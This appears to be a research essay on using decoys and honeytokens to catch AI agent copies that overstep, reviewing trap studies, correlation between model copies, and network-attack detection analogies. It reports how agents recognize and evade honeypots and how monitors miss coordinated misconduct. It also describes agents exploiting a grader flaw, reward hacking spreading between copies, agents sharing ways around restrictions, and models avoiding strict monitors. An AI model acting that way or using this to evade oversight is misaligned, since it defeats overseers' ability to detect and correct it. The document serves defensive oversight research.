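Everyone in the study knew that some texts contained traps, so the study can't show what effect a warning has. Participants also lost nothing by marking a line, and their median answer took 19 seconds. The 37% is best read as a measure of how tempting the traps looked at first sight.

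### Loans, students and one tester

Insiders resemble AI agents more closely than outside attackers do, because insiders and agents both already have legitimate access. In *Behavioral study of users when interacting with active honeytokens*, Shabtai and colleagues asked whether users can tell fake records from genuine ones and whether they misuse data less when they know fakes are present.

In one experiment by Landsborough, Rowe and colleagues, summarized in *WiP* (2024), students played bankers who earned a commission on each loan they approved, and a larger one if they broke the rules by passing the customer to a private lender. When fake applications made up 20% of the list, the fakes led to the detection of every diverted loan. A fake application can't directly reveal that someone diverted a genuine loan, so presumably every student who diverted loans diverted at least one fake.

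This is roughly what probability theory predicts for people who cheat repeatedly. Someone who can't spot the fakes has about an 89% chance of picking at least one when diverting ten loans from a long list, and a 20% chance when diverting only one. The experiment is therefore better evidence about repeated misuse than about a copy that oversteps once. The fakes were also designed to earn large commissions, which should have made them more attractive than the average loan.

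*Towards Identifying Human Actions, Intent, and Severity of APT Attacks* (Chacon, McKeown and Macfarlane, 2020) tested decoys on only one person, an experienced penetration tester, though it is sometimes cited as a test against advanced attackers. The tester attacked a fake web server for about an hour and a half. The researchers had hidden a fake login in the source code of a web page. The tester found it and tried it 36 minutes into the session, then built a long series of password guesses around the fake username.

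Everything on the server was fake, so the tester had no real login to choose, and the trial can't be used to estimate a hit probability. It does show how much the alarms differed in value. Automated scanning tools requested one decoy folder 56,114 times, apparently regardless of the file meant to draw attention to it. The few attempts to use the fake login were much better evidence of what the tester was trying to do.

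Chacon and colleagues took those attempts as proof that a person was at work, because the tester corrected a typing error and completed a partial email address. They wrote that no machine at the time could imitate this. Language-model agents can now do both, so the same alarm no longer shows whether the intruder is a person or a program.

### Language models and the same traps

In July 2026 the security company Horizon3.ai published *Hacking the Hackers* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026), a white paper about giving the Honeyquest questions to 21 language models. It reports that the models marked the trap for attack in 78.5% of cases, more than twice the human rate. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so 92% of the time. The rate was 82% for GPT-5.4, 73% for Claude Opus 4.8, 72% for GPT-5.5 and 61% for Kimi K2 Thinking, the lowest of the 21. The comparison didn't include Google's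 models.

Obvious bait worked especially well. Models took conspicuous passwords and keys 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the type. Traps made people, but not models, significantly less likely to find the real weaknesses. Prinos and colleagues therefore recommend using decoys to raise an alarm but advise against relying on them to draw an AI attacker away from anything valuable.

Their most surprising claim is that models often recognize a trap and attack it anyway. When a model mentioned a trap in its reasoning, it then attacked one 73% of the time. Models that mentioned traps more often were no better at avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98% of its reasoning and Llama 4 Maverick in 10%, but the two attacked traps at similar rates, 73% and 68%.

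Some examples in the white paper make this claim look weaker. In one, Kimi K2.5 correctly called two lines decoys and then attacked a different line, which it had not recognized as a trap. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that nothing in the text looked like deliberate bait, and then attacked the trap. Two other examples fit the claim. One model called a conspicuously named file an obvious honeypot and marked it for attack anyway, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that an old software version might be a honeypot but was worth probing. The questionnaire also includes questions about traps, so a model may mention traps in its reasoning without having found the right one.

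The attack rates may be high partly because the models marked many lines. They also found 77.6% of the real weaknesses, compared with 44% for people, and a model that marks everything of interest, which the questionnaire does not discourage, will mark most traps too. An agent with a task to finish may stop searching at the first password that works, which would give a decoy fewer chances to catch it.

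### Agents on live systems

Fewer trials have tested decoys against agents that can act. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky designed honeytokens to exploit the weaknesses of language models, along with traps that keep an agent busy in a loop. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports that these defenses protected all eleven practice machines in the trial. But the attacking agents had no instructions for recognizing deception.

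Cordeiro and colleagues tested how instructions about deception affect agents' ability to identify honeypots. They ran agents based on three models in eleven network setups and collected 1,544 reports. Without such instructions, the agents correctly identified 19% of the honeypots. When the prompt told them what to look for, they identified 97%, and they mistook the real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time. Both groups encountered the telltale signs about equally often, so the improvement came from the information in the prompt.

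This is the strongest evidence that a specific warning can defeat a decoy, and it fits the human team's experience with the user guide. It applies to widely used honeypots whose signs researchers have published. A random password that a developer plants in its own files has no published signs, though copies could learn about it from one another.

An agent can also recognize a honeypot and still trigger its alarm. The agents judged whether each machine was a honeypot by interacting with it, so an alarm that fires on any contact would already have gone off. A fake password may not raise an alarm, because an agent can read it, decide that it looks wrong and never use it.

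### Leaked keys and simulated judges

Some studies of honeytokens test the detector or the decoy without an intruder who chooses between real and fake. Chauhan and Revankar tested a program that scans an agent's output for leaked fake keys. On a small set of scenarios, the program caught 99% of leaks of a single fake key.

The fakes did much worse in broader tests. Scanning for fake keys detected 30% of attacks in a collection of public attack prompts. It detected only three (6%) of 50 artificial conversations in which the attacker extracted information a little at a time. A monitor that added up signs of leakage over the whole conversation caught 90% of them. These scanning rates are far below 99% because that figure applies only when a fake key has leaked in full, while many attacks reveal something else or reveal the key in pieces.

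A fake password that raises an alarm when someone tries to log in with it avoids part of this problem, because it works whatever form the password was in when it left the system, as long as the thief eventually uses it. But the alarm comes later, possibly after the copy has finished its run.

Chauhan and Revankar also measured false alarms, which most of these trials don't measure because every participant is an attacker. They used 1,000 harmless prompts and report a false-alarm rate of 0.00 for the scan. Even if none of the prompts caused a false alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 300 false alarms a day for a developer with 100,000 daily runs. A much larger test is needed to show that the rate is negligible.

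In *PHANTOM*, Weinberg (2026) describes a program that fills fake keys and configuration files with details from a particular organization, such as the names of its services, to make them believable. Weinberg generated 32 fakes this way for four example organizations and compared them with 32 generic ones. The tailored fakes scored 0.778 out of 1 for believability and the generic ones 0.576. The paper also reports that "human acceptance" rose from 6.2% to 100%.

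No people took part in that test. A formula scored each fake, and any fake above a fixed score counted as having fooled a human reviewer. The score rose when a fake contained the organization's own terms, which the program inserts, so the improvement was nearly guaranteed. Weinberg also simulated the three automated scanners, which flagged 13% of the tailored fakes and 39% of the generic ones. These results show that the program does what its author intended, but the test didn't measure whether an intruder would use the fakes.

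The trials also leave open whether believability matters much for AI agents. Prinos and colleagues found that models take even crude bait, which suggests that developers may not need to tailor decoys. But crude bait may stop working once training data or a shared note describes it. A direct comparison would test the same agents on crude and tailored decoys, with and without a warning.

### Recognizing a test is not recognizing a decoy

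Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test and not in real use. It affects every trial of decoys with AI agents, because a model may behave differently when it knows that nothing is at stake. It might touch a decoy that it would avoid in real work, as the human testers may have done when alarms had no consequences, and this would make decoys look more effective than they are. Or it might behave unusually well because it expects to be graded, which would make decoys look less effective than they are.

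A high rate of evaluation awareness would be only partial evidence that a model can recognize decoys in real work. A model can recognize a test from clues across the whole setting, such as an invented company, a task that seems too neat, or files with no history. A decoy in a company's working systems has real surroundings, so those clues are absent and the model has to find something wrong with one password among many. Conversely, a model that can't tell whether it is being tested might still notice that no program ever uses a certain password.

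Decoys are also rarer in real systems than in most trials, which makes suspicion less useful to the intruder. Suppose an intruder at the company with 95 real passwords and 5 decoys suspects decoys 15% of the time and real passwords 9% of the time, like the people in Honeyquest. On average, it will suspect about nine real passwords and fewer than one decoy. If it avoids every password it suspects, it gives up those real passwords and still faces more than four of the five decoys. The base-rate problem that makes detection harder for defenders helps them here.

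The advantage disappears if the intruder knows what to look for. At the rates that Cordeiro and colleagues measured for agents with that knowledge, the intruder would suspect between five and six passwords, and about 88% of its suspicions would be correct. Both calculations use rates from other kinds of decoy, so they only illustrate the difference. But they suggest that a developer should worry less about whether its model is suspicious in general than about whether the model has learned to recognize the decoys in use.

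None of the attackers in these trials had overstepped on its own initiative, either. The people were doing a job, and the models were told to look for weaknesses. A coding agent that gets stuck and tries a password it shouldn't use isn't searching for the best target and may take whatever is closest. It could be more or less likely to hit a decoy than an agent told to attack. To measure this likelihood, a developer would have to place decoys in ordinary tasks and count how often agents touch them without encouragement.

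### Intruders who compare notes

Most of these trials estimate the hit probability for an intruder working alone. In the Tularosa study, researchers put dividers between workstations and told participants not to discuss the task. This made the comparison cleaner but less realistic, since over 70% of the testers said they usually work in teams. The three-person case study is the exception, because its participants shared everything as they worked.

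In Honeyquest, people attacked traps in 37% of cases and recognized them in 15%. As a rough estimate, if a group has the same ratio and the first member to recognize a decoy instantly warns the rest, the chance that someone touches the decoy before anyone recognizes it is 37/(37 + 15), or about 71%, regardless of the group's size.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. If the one Tularosa tester who identified some decoys had shared warnings with colleagues, several would have been false warnings about real machines. Colleagues who believed them would have avoided real targets, which helps the defender. In the case study, the whole team avoided real machines that it had wrongly labeled as decoys. A developer can't count on such errors, but a model in which every warning is correct probably overstates the damage from sharing.

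The averages in these trials also don't show how much intruders resemble one another. Claude Opus 4.8 attacked 73% of the traps, which could mean that every trap has a 73% chance of catching any given copy. Three independent copies would then all miss a given trap only 2% of the time. Or it could mean that the model always attacks the same 73% of the traps and never the other 27%, so any number of copies would all miss the same ones. The white paper's 10,962 answers work out to three per model per question, which is enough to start telling these cases apart, but the paper reports only the averages.

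## Experiments on how alike copies of one model behave

Most available measurements of how alike copies behave come from exam questions, a card game and office tasks, not from decoys. They still give an idea of the correlation ρ in the beta-binomial formula, which determines how much a thousand copies improve on ten.

### Thirty copies and the same question

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, had up to 30 copies of a model answer the same questions separately. They tested 13 fairly small models that anyone can download. If p_k is the chance that a copy answers question k correctly, and p̄ is the average of these chances, the correlation between two copies is

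ρ = Var(p_k) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

The correlation between copies' answers is 0 if every question is equally hard for the model, and 1 if all copies get the same questions right and the same questions wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured values from 0.53 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.78. In the earlier table for decoys with an average hit probability of 1%, a correlation of 0.3 was enough to limit the chance of detecting 1,000 copies to 14%.

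One copy is enough to set off a tripwire, so the closest equivalent is the chance that at least one of 30 copies finds the right answer. The table compares the measured chance with two calculated values. The first assumes the copies are independent, and the second uses the beta-binomial formula with the mean correlation of 0.78.

| Test | One copy | 30 copies if independent | 30 copies by the formula | 30 copies as measured |
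|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 34% | over 99.9% | 54% | 54% |
| The same with larger numbers | 18% | 99.7% | 32% | 29% |
| Competition mathematics | 30% | over 99.9% | 48% | 47% |
| Difficult general knowledge | 52% | over 99.9% | 72% | 68% |
| Science questions | 83% | over 99.9% | 93% | 88% |

This is a rough check because the measured figures are averages over all 13 models. The formula still comes within five points of them each time, while assuming independence gives errors of up to 71 points.

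The correlation depends on whether the models reason before answering. The two that did had a mean correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.81 for the rest, which had to give an answer before explaining it. AI agents usually reason at length before they act, so their correlation may also be lower.

Newer models made highly correlated mistakes even so. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026), language models read the opening of a game of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and inferred which of two signaling conventions each player was using. Beaumaster and Schrater then calculated how many independent copies would all be wrong as rarely as three real ones. If a copy is wrong with average probability e, that number is

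ln(chance that all three are wrong) / ln(e)

The results below cover players about whom the models had some evidence.

| Model | One copy wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent | Three copies are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% | 1.11 |

Under the beta-binomial formula, these figures correspond to correlations of about 0.47 and 0.83. Claude Opus 5.5 made far fewer mistakes than GPT-5.4-mini, but its copies usually made them together. When one copy of Opus misread a player, three others did too 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. Letting Opus reason with 13 times as many tokens per answer only changed the figure of 1.11 to 1.10.

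If decoys follow the same pattern, a model that gets better at spotting them will fall for fewer, and its copies will tend to fall for the same ones. This is another reason to plant different kinds of decoys.

### Repeated runs of whole tasks

Copies of an agent can get nearly identical results even on tasks with many steps, which give them more chances to diverge. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same 50 computer tasks. The model fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two tasks in four runs, and six tasks in none. Those counts imply a correlation of about 0.93 between runs.

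*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of professional work in business software, instead gives examples of the same model scoring very differently across runs. On one expense-reimbursement task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. The paper chose these cases to illustrate variation, so they don't provide an average correlation, but they show that a figure from one set of tasks may not apply to another.

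Copies can also reach the same result by different routes. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes earlier work on 500 programming tasks in which repeated runs began to diverge within the first few percent of the text they generated. Two copies may both fix a bug even though only one opens the folder containing the decoy. Agreement on results could therefore overstate how often copies touch the same decoys. A developer could measure that overlap directly by recording which files each copy opens.

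All these figures describe copies with the same task. Copies with different tasks should be less dependent because they face different situations, except where those situations share something, such as a type of decoy that the model always recognizes.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using a second model reduces the dependence but doesn't remove it. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a mean correlation of 0.54 between five models of similar size from different developers, compared with 0.78 between copies of one model. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between the errors of three different models.

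*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

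This matters most for monitors, because a developer can use one model as its agent and another to check the agent's work. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge answers from other models without seeing the correct solutions. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. The answers were to exam questions, so the study doesn't measure how often a monitor overlooks misconduct by a similar model. But it suggests that a developer should test each pairing of monitor and agent, because a monitor that works well on one model may be too lenient with another.

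### Forecasting rare behavior

Developers can usually test far fewer situations before deployment than their agents will encounter afterward. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has less than a 10% chance of revealing the misbehavior, but a million runs in deployment will contain about 100 cases.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such risks from small samples. They don't just record whether a model misbehaves on each request. They measure the probability p that it will, which may be tiny but is rarely the same for two requests. They then convert each probability into a score,

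−ln(−ln p)

and look at the highest scores. As the number of requests n grows, the highest score to expect rises roughly in a straight line with ln n. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

Researchers tested the forecasting method at Anthropic on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down. It underestimated the risk in 34% of the main misuse forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

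From the individual probabilities, Jones and colleagues also calculate the chance of at least one case of misconduct:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

Here each request is a separate draw from the range of possible situations. The result can be very different if many copies get the same task. Suppose one task in 1,000 always makes the model misbehave and the others never do. If 1,000 copies get different, randomly chosen tasks, there is a 63% chance that at least one misbehaves. If all 1,000 get the same randomly chosen task, there is a 0.1% chance that they all misbehave and a 99.9% chance that none do.

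The method is also poorly suited to judging tripwires, because it estimates how high the probability of misconduct gets in the worst situations, while a tripwire's failures depend on the situations where the hit probability is close to zero. Jones and colleagues also assume that deployment resembles the test, which may not hold once copies read one another's work. They checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test.

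Seeing examples of rare misconduct would help developers put decoys where a misbehaving copy is likely to go. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples of a rare behavior. No earlier training method beat the simple approach of sampling from the model until real examples appear and then training the model on them. Collecting those real examples is hardest for the rarest behaviors.

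### How cheating spreads

Copies can also become more alike during a run because they see what the others do. In *Import AI 472*, Clark describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematics problems to 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their instructions forbade cheating. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a library of every solution the automatic grader had accepted.

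The run began at 11:18. By 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 problems, and then one of them found a flaw in the grader. The group took 27 minutes to get false solutions accepted for all 34 remaining problems. Nine agents exploited the flaw readily, five refused at first but later joined in, 24 objected, and 62 never noticed. Some of the five who changed their minds had seen false solutions accepted and concluded that the threat of punishment was a bluff. Each problem closed as soon as any agent had a solution accepted, so honest agents lost the chance to solve the problems on which others had cheated.

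The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the cheating recurred in independent runs. The agents had the same weights, but each had its own persona and history. Of the 38 that knew about a flaw that let them cheat, 14 used it and 24 objected. One copy's cheating therefore showed that others might cheat too, but it was a poor guide to what any particular copy would do. Clark's newsletter also covers a real case from 2026, in which OpenAI agents told one another how to get around their restrictions.

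Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how reward hacking spreads between agents in controlled experiments. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. They could fail the test honestly, report it, or cheat by writing code to fit it, which the rules forbade. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams with a shared record, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

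In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that then saw it cheated too. A developer that stops only the copy that set off an alarm may have the same problem, because other copies can still read its work. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the cheating from spreading.

In larger groups of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and Vaid planted one cheater. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, an increase of about 40% per round. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. A developer that tested only the second problem would have concluded that cheating doesn't spread.

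Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. This difference may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

### When nobody in a team feels responsible

Agents can also do harm together without any of them breaking a rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which one agent managed eight programmer agents, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for it to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible,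 so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

Programs built by teams running on Claude Mythos Preview caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than programs built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for two other models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a single agent, or testing a team on only one task, would not have predicted these results.

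Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. They had a language model read the agents' transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it endangered patients, and to try to fix it. The gap averaged 24 points across all five models, and it shrank to 4 points once the analysis accounted for those three behaviors. The link was much weaker for the news recommender.

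Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's files. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their agents faced a hard choice between two goals rather than a temptation to break rules. But the results suggest that a copy may see another copy cause harm and do nothing because the problem falls outside its own task.

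### Copies that report misconduct

Copies that report misconduct could themselves serve as alarms and, unlike decoys, could catch misconduct that never touches anything the developer planted. Witnesses were common in some of these experiments. In the DeepMind run, 24 of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw (63%) objected. If each witness reported misconduct at that rate, at least one of three independent witnesses would raise an alarm 95% of the time. If three copies are worth only 1.11 to 1.64 independent ones, as in the card game, the chance is between 67% and 81%.

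Somebody also has to read the reports promptly. DeepMind's agents could send complaints to the organizers, but nobody monitored the channel during the run. Staff who had read the first complaint would have had less than 27 minutes to stop the cheating before the problems ran out, so a report that waited for a daily review would have come too late.

Reports to other agents can help too. In Vaid's large groups, when honest agents sent messages naming the faulty test and the rule, the cheating rate was 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. The timing of the messages mattered. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after such a message if the record didn't say whether the cheat had been accepted, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted. The offender also learns from a public message that another copy has noticed, so a developer that wants to investigate quietly needs a private channel as well.

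The developer should decide who receives the reports. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models could report their own misbehavior to an AI monitor or to human monitors of varying strictness. Even when their instructions required or rewarded reporting, they called the stricter human monitors less often and almost never called the strictest. A copy that reports on another may have less reason to prefer a lenient monitor, but the experiment didn't test that.

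Copies may also judge one another's work too leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the safety and correctness of actions such as changes to code. Models were more lenient when an action appeared as their own earlier work in the same conversation. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in a file. Merely telling a model that the same model had written the code had little effect. A copy that reviews another's work in a new conversation should therefore avoid most of this bias, though it may still miss the same problems the other copy missed. The experiments didn't test models that deliberately protect their own copies.

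A copy may also see too little to recognize misconduct. In a multi-agent study, the UK's AI Security Institute found that monitors watching one agent at a time did worse when the misconduct was divided among several agents. A copy that sees only its own task and a few messages would have the same difficulty.

False reports could be as much of a burden as false alarms from decoys. A developer could plant known misconduct in some test runs and leave others clean, then count how many copies report a problem in each kind of run. This would measure how often copies miss misconduct and how often they report ordinary work by mistake.

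## What network defenders measured when attacks came from many machines

The largest groups in Vaid's experiments had 256 agents. Attacks on computer networks have involved thousands or even millions of machines under common control, and researchers have recorded some of these attacks in detail. The machines weren't AI agents, but the records show which alarms can detect a large group whose members each do very little.

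### A worm that spread in ten minutes

Early on January 25, 2003, a computer worm called Slammer began spreading through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had already released a fix, but many machines didn't have it. Each infected machine sent copies of the worm to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Infections by Code-Red, an earlier worm, had doubled about every 37 minutes. Slammer reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000.

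Researchers tracked the Slammer worm with sensors on several blocks of internet addresses. The most precise sensor, at the University of Wisconsin, recorded everything that arrived at an unused network. Together, the sensors covered one internet address in 16,384, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). That was enough to measure the worm's growth and find most infected machines, but not to find where it started. In the early phase, an infected machine sent about 4,000 packets a second on average. If it picked addresses at random, it would reach a sensor about every four seconds.

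The worm's author made mistakes in the random-number generator that picked addresses, so each infected machine cycled through only part of the internet, and many never reached a sensor. But the machines started from different numbers, so together they covered the whole internet about evenly, and the sensors still gave a good estimate of the total traffic. Without the varied starting points, the worm would have left large parts of the internet untouched no matter how many machines it infected, and sensors in those parts would have recorded nothing.

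The weights shared by copies of an AI model are like the faulty generator, and the copies' different tasks and partly random output are like the starting points. A decoy in a place the model tends to avoid can still catch a copy if the tasks vary enough to send some copies there.

The sensors recorded Slammer almost from the start, but nobody could act in time. Many sites were blocking the worm's packets within an hour, which was fast for human staff. By then the worm had infected almost every machine it could, so the filters only reduced the traffic. Conditions for filtering were also ideal, because the packets were easy to recognize and used a port, or numbered channel, that carried little important traffic. If the worm had used the port for web pages, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm did.

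Moore and colleagues concluded that defenses against such worms have to be automatic. They also pointed out that Slammer was easy to identify only because it kept sending packets. If it had stopped after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many infected machines might never have been found. AI agents' runs often end quickly, so a developer that looks only at what its agents are doing now could miss misconduct in finished runs.

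### Three million sources with a few probes each

Slammer was easy to detect because every infected machine was so active. Each machine was much less active in a 2011 scan by the Sality botnet, a group of infected computers that take orders from one operator. From January 31 to February 12, the botnet searched the internet for servers that handle phone calls. Dainotti, King and colleagues reconstructed the search in *Analysis of a “/0” Stealth Scan from a Botnet*, using a sensor at the University of California San Diego that covered one internet address in 256, or about 16.8 million addresses.

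The sensor received 20.3 million probes from 2,954,108 source addresses. The average source probed fewer than seven of the sensor's addresses in twelve days, and more than a third of the sources sent only one probe. Even in the busiest phase, a small network with 256 addresses would have received about 34 probes a day, most likely each from a different source.

Many intrusion detectors count how often a single source probes the network within an hour. Dainotti and colleagues argue that such a detector would have missed the scan even if it had monitored all of the sensor's addresses. That is true for the typical source but can't be true for the busiest one, which reached 17,613 of the sensor's addresses, an average of more than 60 an hour. But an alarm about that source would have identified one persistent scanner without revealing the other three million sources.

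The combined data were far more informative. With only as much coverage as the sensors that tracked Slammer, the researchers would have seen no trace of at least eight out of nine sources, but they would still have recorded about 316,000 probes.

Those probes also followed a pattern that no single source revealed. All the infected computers worked through the addresses in the same unusual order for the full twelve days, regardless of speed. They also divided the addresses among themselves with little overlap, so their probes reached 86.6% of the sensor's addresses. If the sources had picked addresses independently, the same number of probes would have reached about 70%.

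An internet outage in Egypt gave further evidence that the computers depended on orders. Most of the country was offline when the scan began, and the sensor received no probes from there. Yet some Egyptian machines with a different infection, called Conficker, still sent packets out, because Conficker spreads without instructions. Egyptian computers joined the scan once the country's connections returned on February 2. Cutting a shared channel can therefore stop a group that needs orders, but it wouldn't stop AI copies that each misbehave without them.

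The count of three million addresses may not match the number of computers, because a computer could have changed addresses during the twelve days, and several computers could have shared one. Symantec had estimated that the whole botnet had about a million machines.

The study also doesn't show that anyone could have raised an alarm at the time. Dainotti and colleagues identified the probes by a distinctive pattern in their text and leave open how a system could detect such a scan automatically. They suggest the number of different sources is a better signal than the number of packets. In reports pooled from many small sensors, the daily number of sources probing for phone servers rose almost tenfold during the scan. But some services attract so much constant probing that a similar increase would be hard to notice.

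### Failed logins across a whole laboratory

Attackers have also spread password guesses over many machines. An early report, *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008), described a system that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from unique addresses. Few sources tried often enough to trigger an automatic block, but they were obviously coordinated because their combined attempts followed a single alphabetical list of usernames.

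In *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, Javed and Paxson (2013) looked for stealthy password-guessing attacks spread across many machines. They used login records from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory from 2005 to 2012, covering 4,364 users and 2,243 servers. They first removed 7,476 machines that guessed fast enough for a simple detector to catch. They then divided the remaining login attempts into groups of 100 and counted the failures in each group, regardless of source.

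About seven logins in 100 normally failed, with a standard deviation of about four. The counts varied more than they would have if each login had failed independently, because some people mistype more than others and someone who has forgotten a password usually fails several times in a row. The beta-binomial distribution fitted the data much better. Javed and Paxson used it to set the limit for a CUSUM detector, which keeps a running total of evidence. They calculated that the detector would need about five groups of 100 logins to raise an alarm if failures rose by ten per 100. The laboratory had about 500 logins a day, so the delay was about one day.

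Javed and Paxson also calculated that the detector would raise one false alarm per 3,720 groups. At five groups a day, that is about four false alarms in eight years. The paper gives the expected number as 16, apparently because of an arithmetic slip. When they removed the attacks they could identify from the records and ran the detector on the rest, it raised 12. False alarms were about three times as common as they had calculated, perhaps because a group with many failures tends to follow another. A developer that sets alarm limits by formula should expect similar errors and check the limits against real activity.

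In the full records, the method flagged 99 attack periods, nine of which were false alarms. The other 90 belonged to 35 campaigns and involved 9,306 attacking machines. Two campaigns broke in, one of which the laboratory apparently never noticed.

Whether a detector could catch these campaigns depended on which attempts it added together. A detector that judged each machine's attempts on each server separately would have missed all 35 campaigns, because an attacking machine typically made only about two attempts an hour on any one server. A detector that added up each machine's attempts across all the servers could have caught a large fraction of them. At least three campaigns would have escaped that detector too and were visible only in the total for all machines. In one of these, 1,734 machines averaged fewer than six attempts an hour each over about a month.

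This suggests that a developer of AI agents should first add up everything each copy does across the company's systems, then combine the activity of many copies. The first step is simpler and in this case would have provided much of the benefit, but the second is still necessary to catch campaigns in which each copy does very little.

Javed and Paxson still had to work out which machines were responsible for the rise in failures. They discarded about three-quarters of the initial alarms because a single busy machine had caused them. In the remaining periods, they set aside any machine that had previously logged in to the same account, since its owner had probably just mistyped the password. Then they looked for what the other machines had in common. In 62 of the 90 genuine attack periods, the machines tried the same set of servers. In another 25, they tried the same username, "root", the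 standard administrator account. Only three periods had no common feature. The method labeled just 37 innocent machines as attackers.

Much of this sorting was manual, and nobody knows how many campaigns the method missed. Javed and Paxson estimated that an attacker making fewer than about 45 guesses a day would stay below their chosen detection threshold.

The check on past logins would also be less useful for AI agents. A new copy has no login history of its own. If the developer uses the history of earlier copies instead, the check will clear a copy that misuses access the model has always had.

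### Accounts that act in step

A large group of machines has to divide the work or share a target, and either can leave a pattern in the combined data even when no single machine stands out.

| Attack | Sources | Activity of an average source | Pattern in the combined data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 machines | 4,000 packets a second | Traffic that doubled every few seconds |
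| Botnet scan, 2011 | 2.95 million addresses | 7 probes of the sensor in 12 days | One common order of targets |
| A password campaign, 2009 | 1,734 machines | 5.6 attempts an hour | More failed logins, on the same servers |

Some detectors look for coordination directly. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that researchers at Duke University and Facebook built to find fake and hijacked accounts. The researchers had observed that such accounts usually perform "loosely synchronized actions", so SynchroTrap groups accounts by how similar their actions are, without needing to judge whether any single action is suspicious.

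Comparing which pages accounts like can reveal coordination, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a social network has 10,000 pages and each honest user likes 20 of them at random. Fewer than one pair of users in a billion would have five likes in common. A million users form about 500 billion pairs, so roughly 140 pairs would match by coincidence. But a hundred accounts all liking the same five pages would be practically impossible without coordination. Real users don't choose at random, and many like the same popular pages, so a real system has to allow for innocent similarity. Comparing when the accounts acted also helps, because unconnected users who like the same pages rarely do so at the same time.

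Similar behavior without coordination is a much bigger problem with AI agents. A thousand copies of one model with similar tasks may open the same files in the same order just because they have the same weights. A system that treated this as a sign of coordination would constantly raise false alarms.

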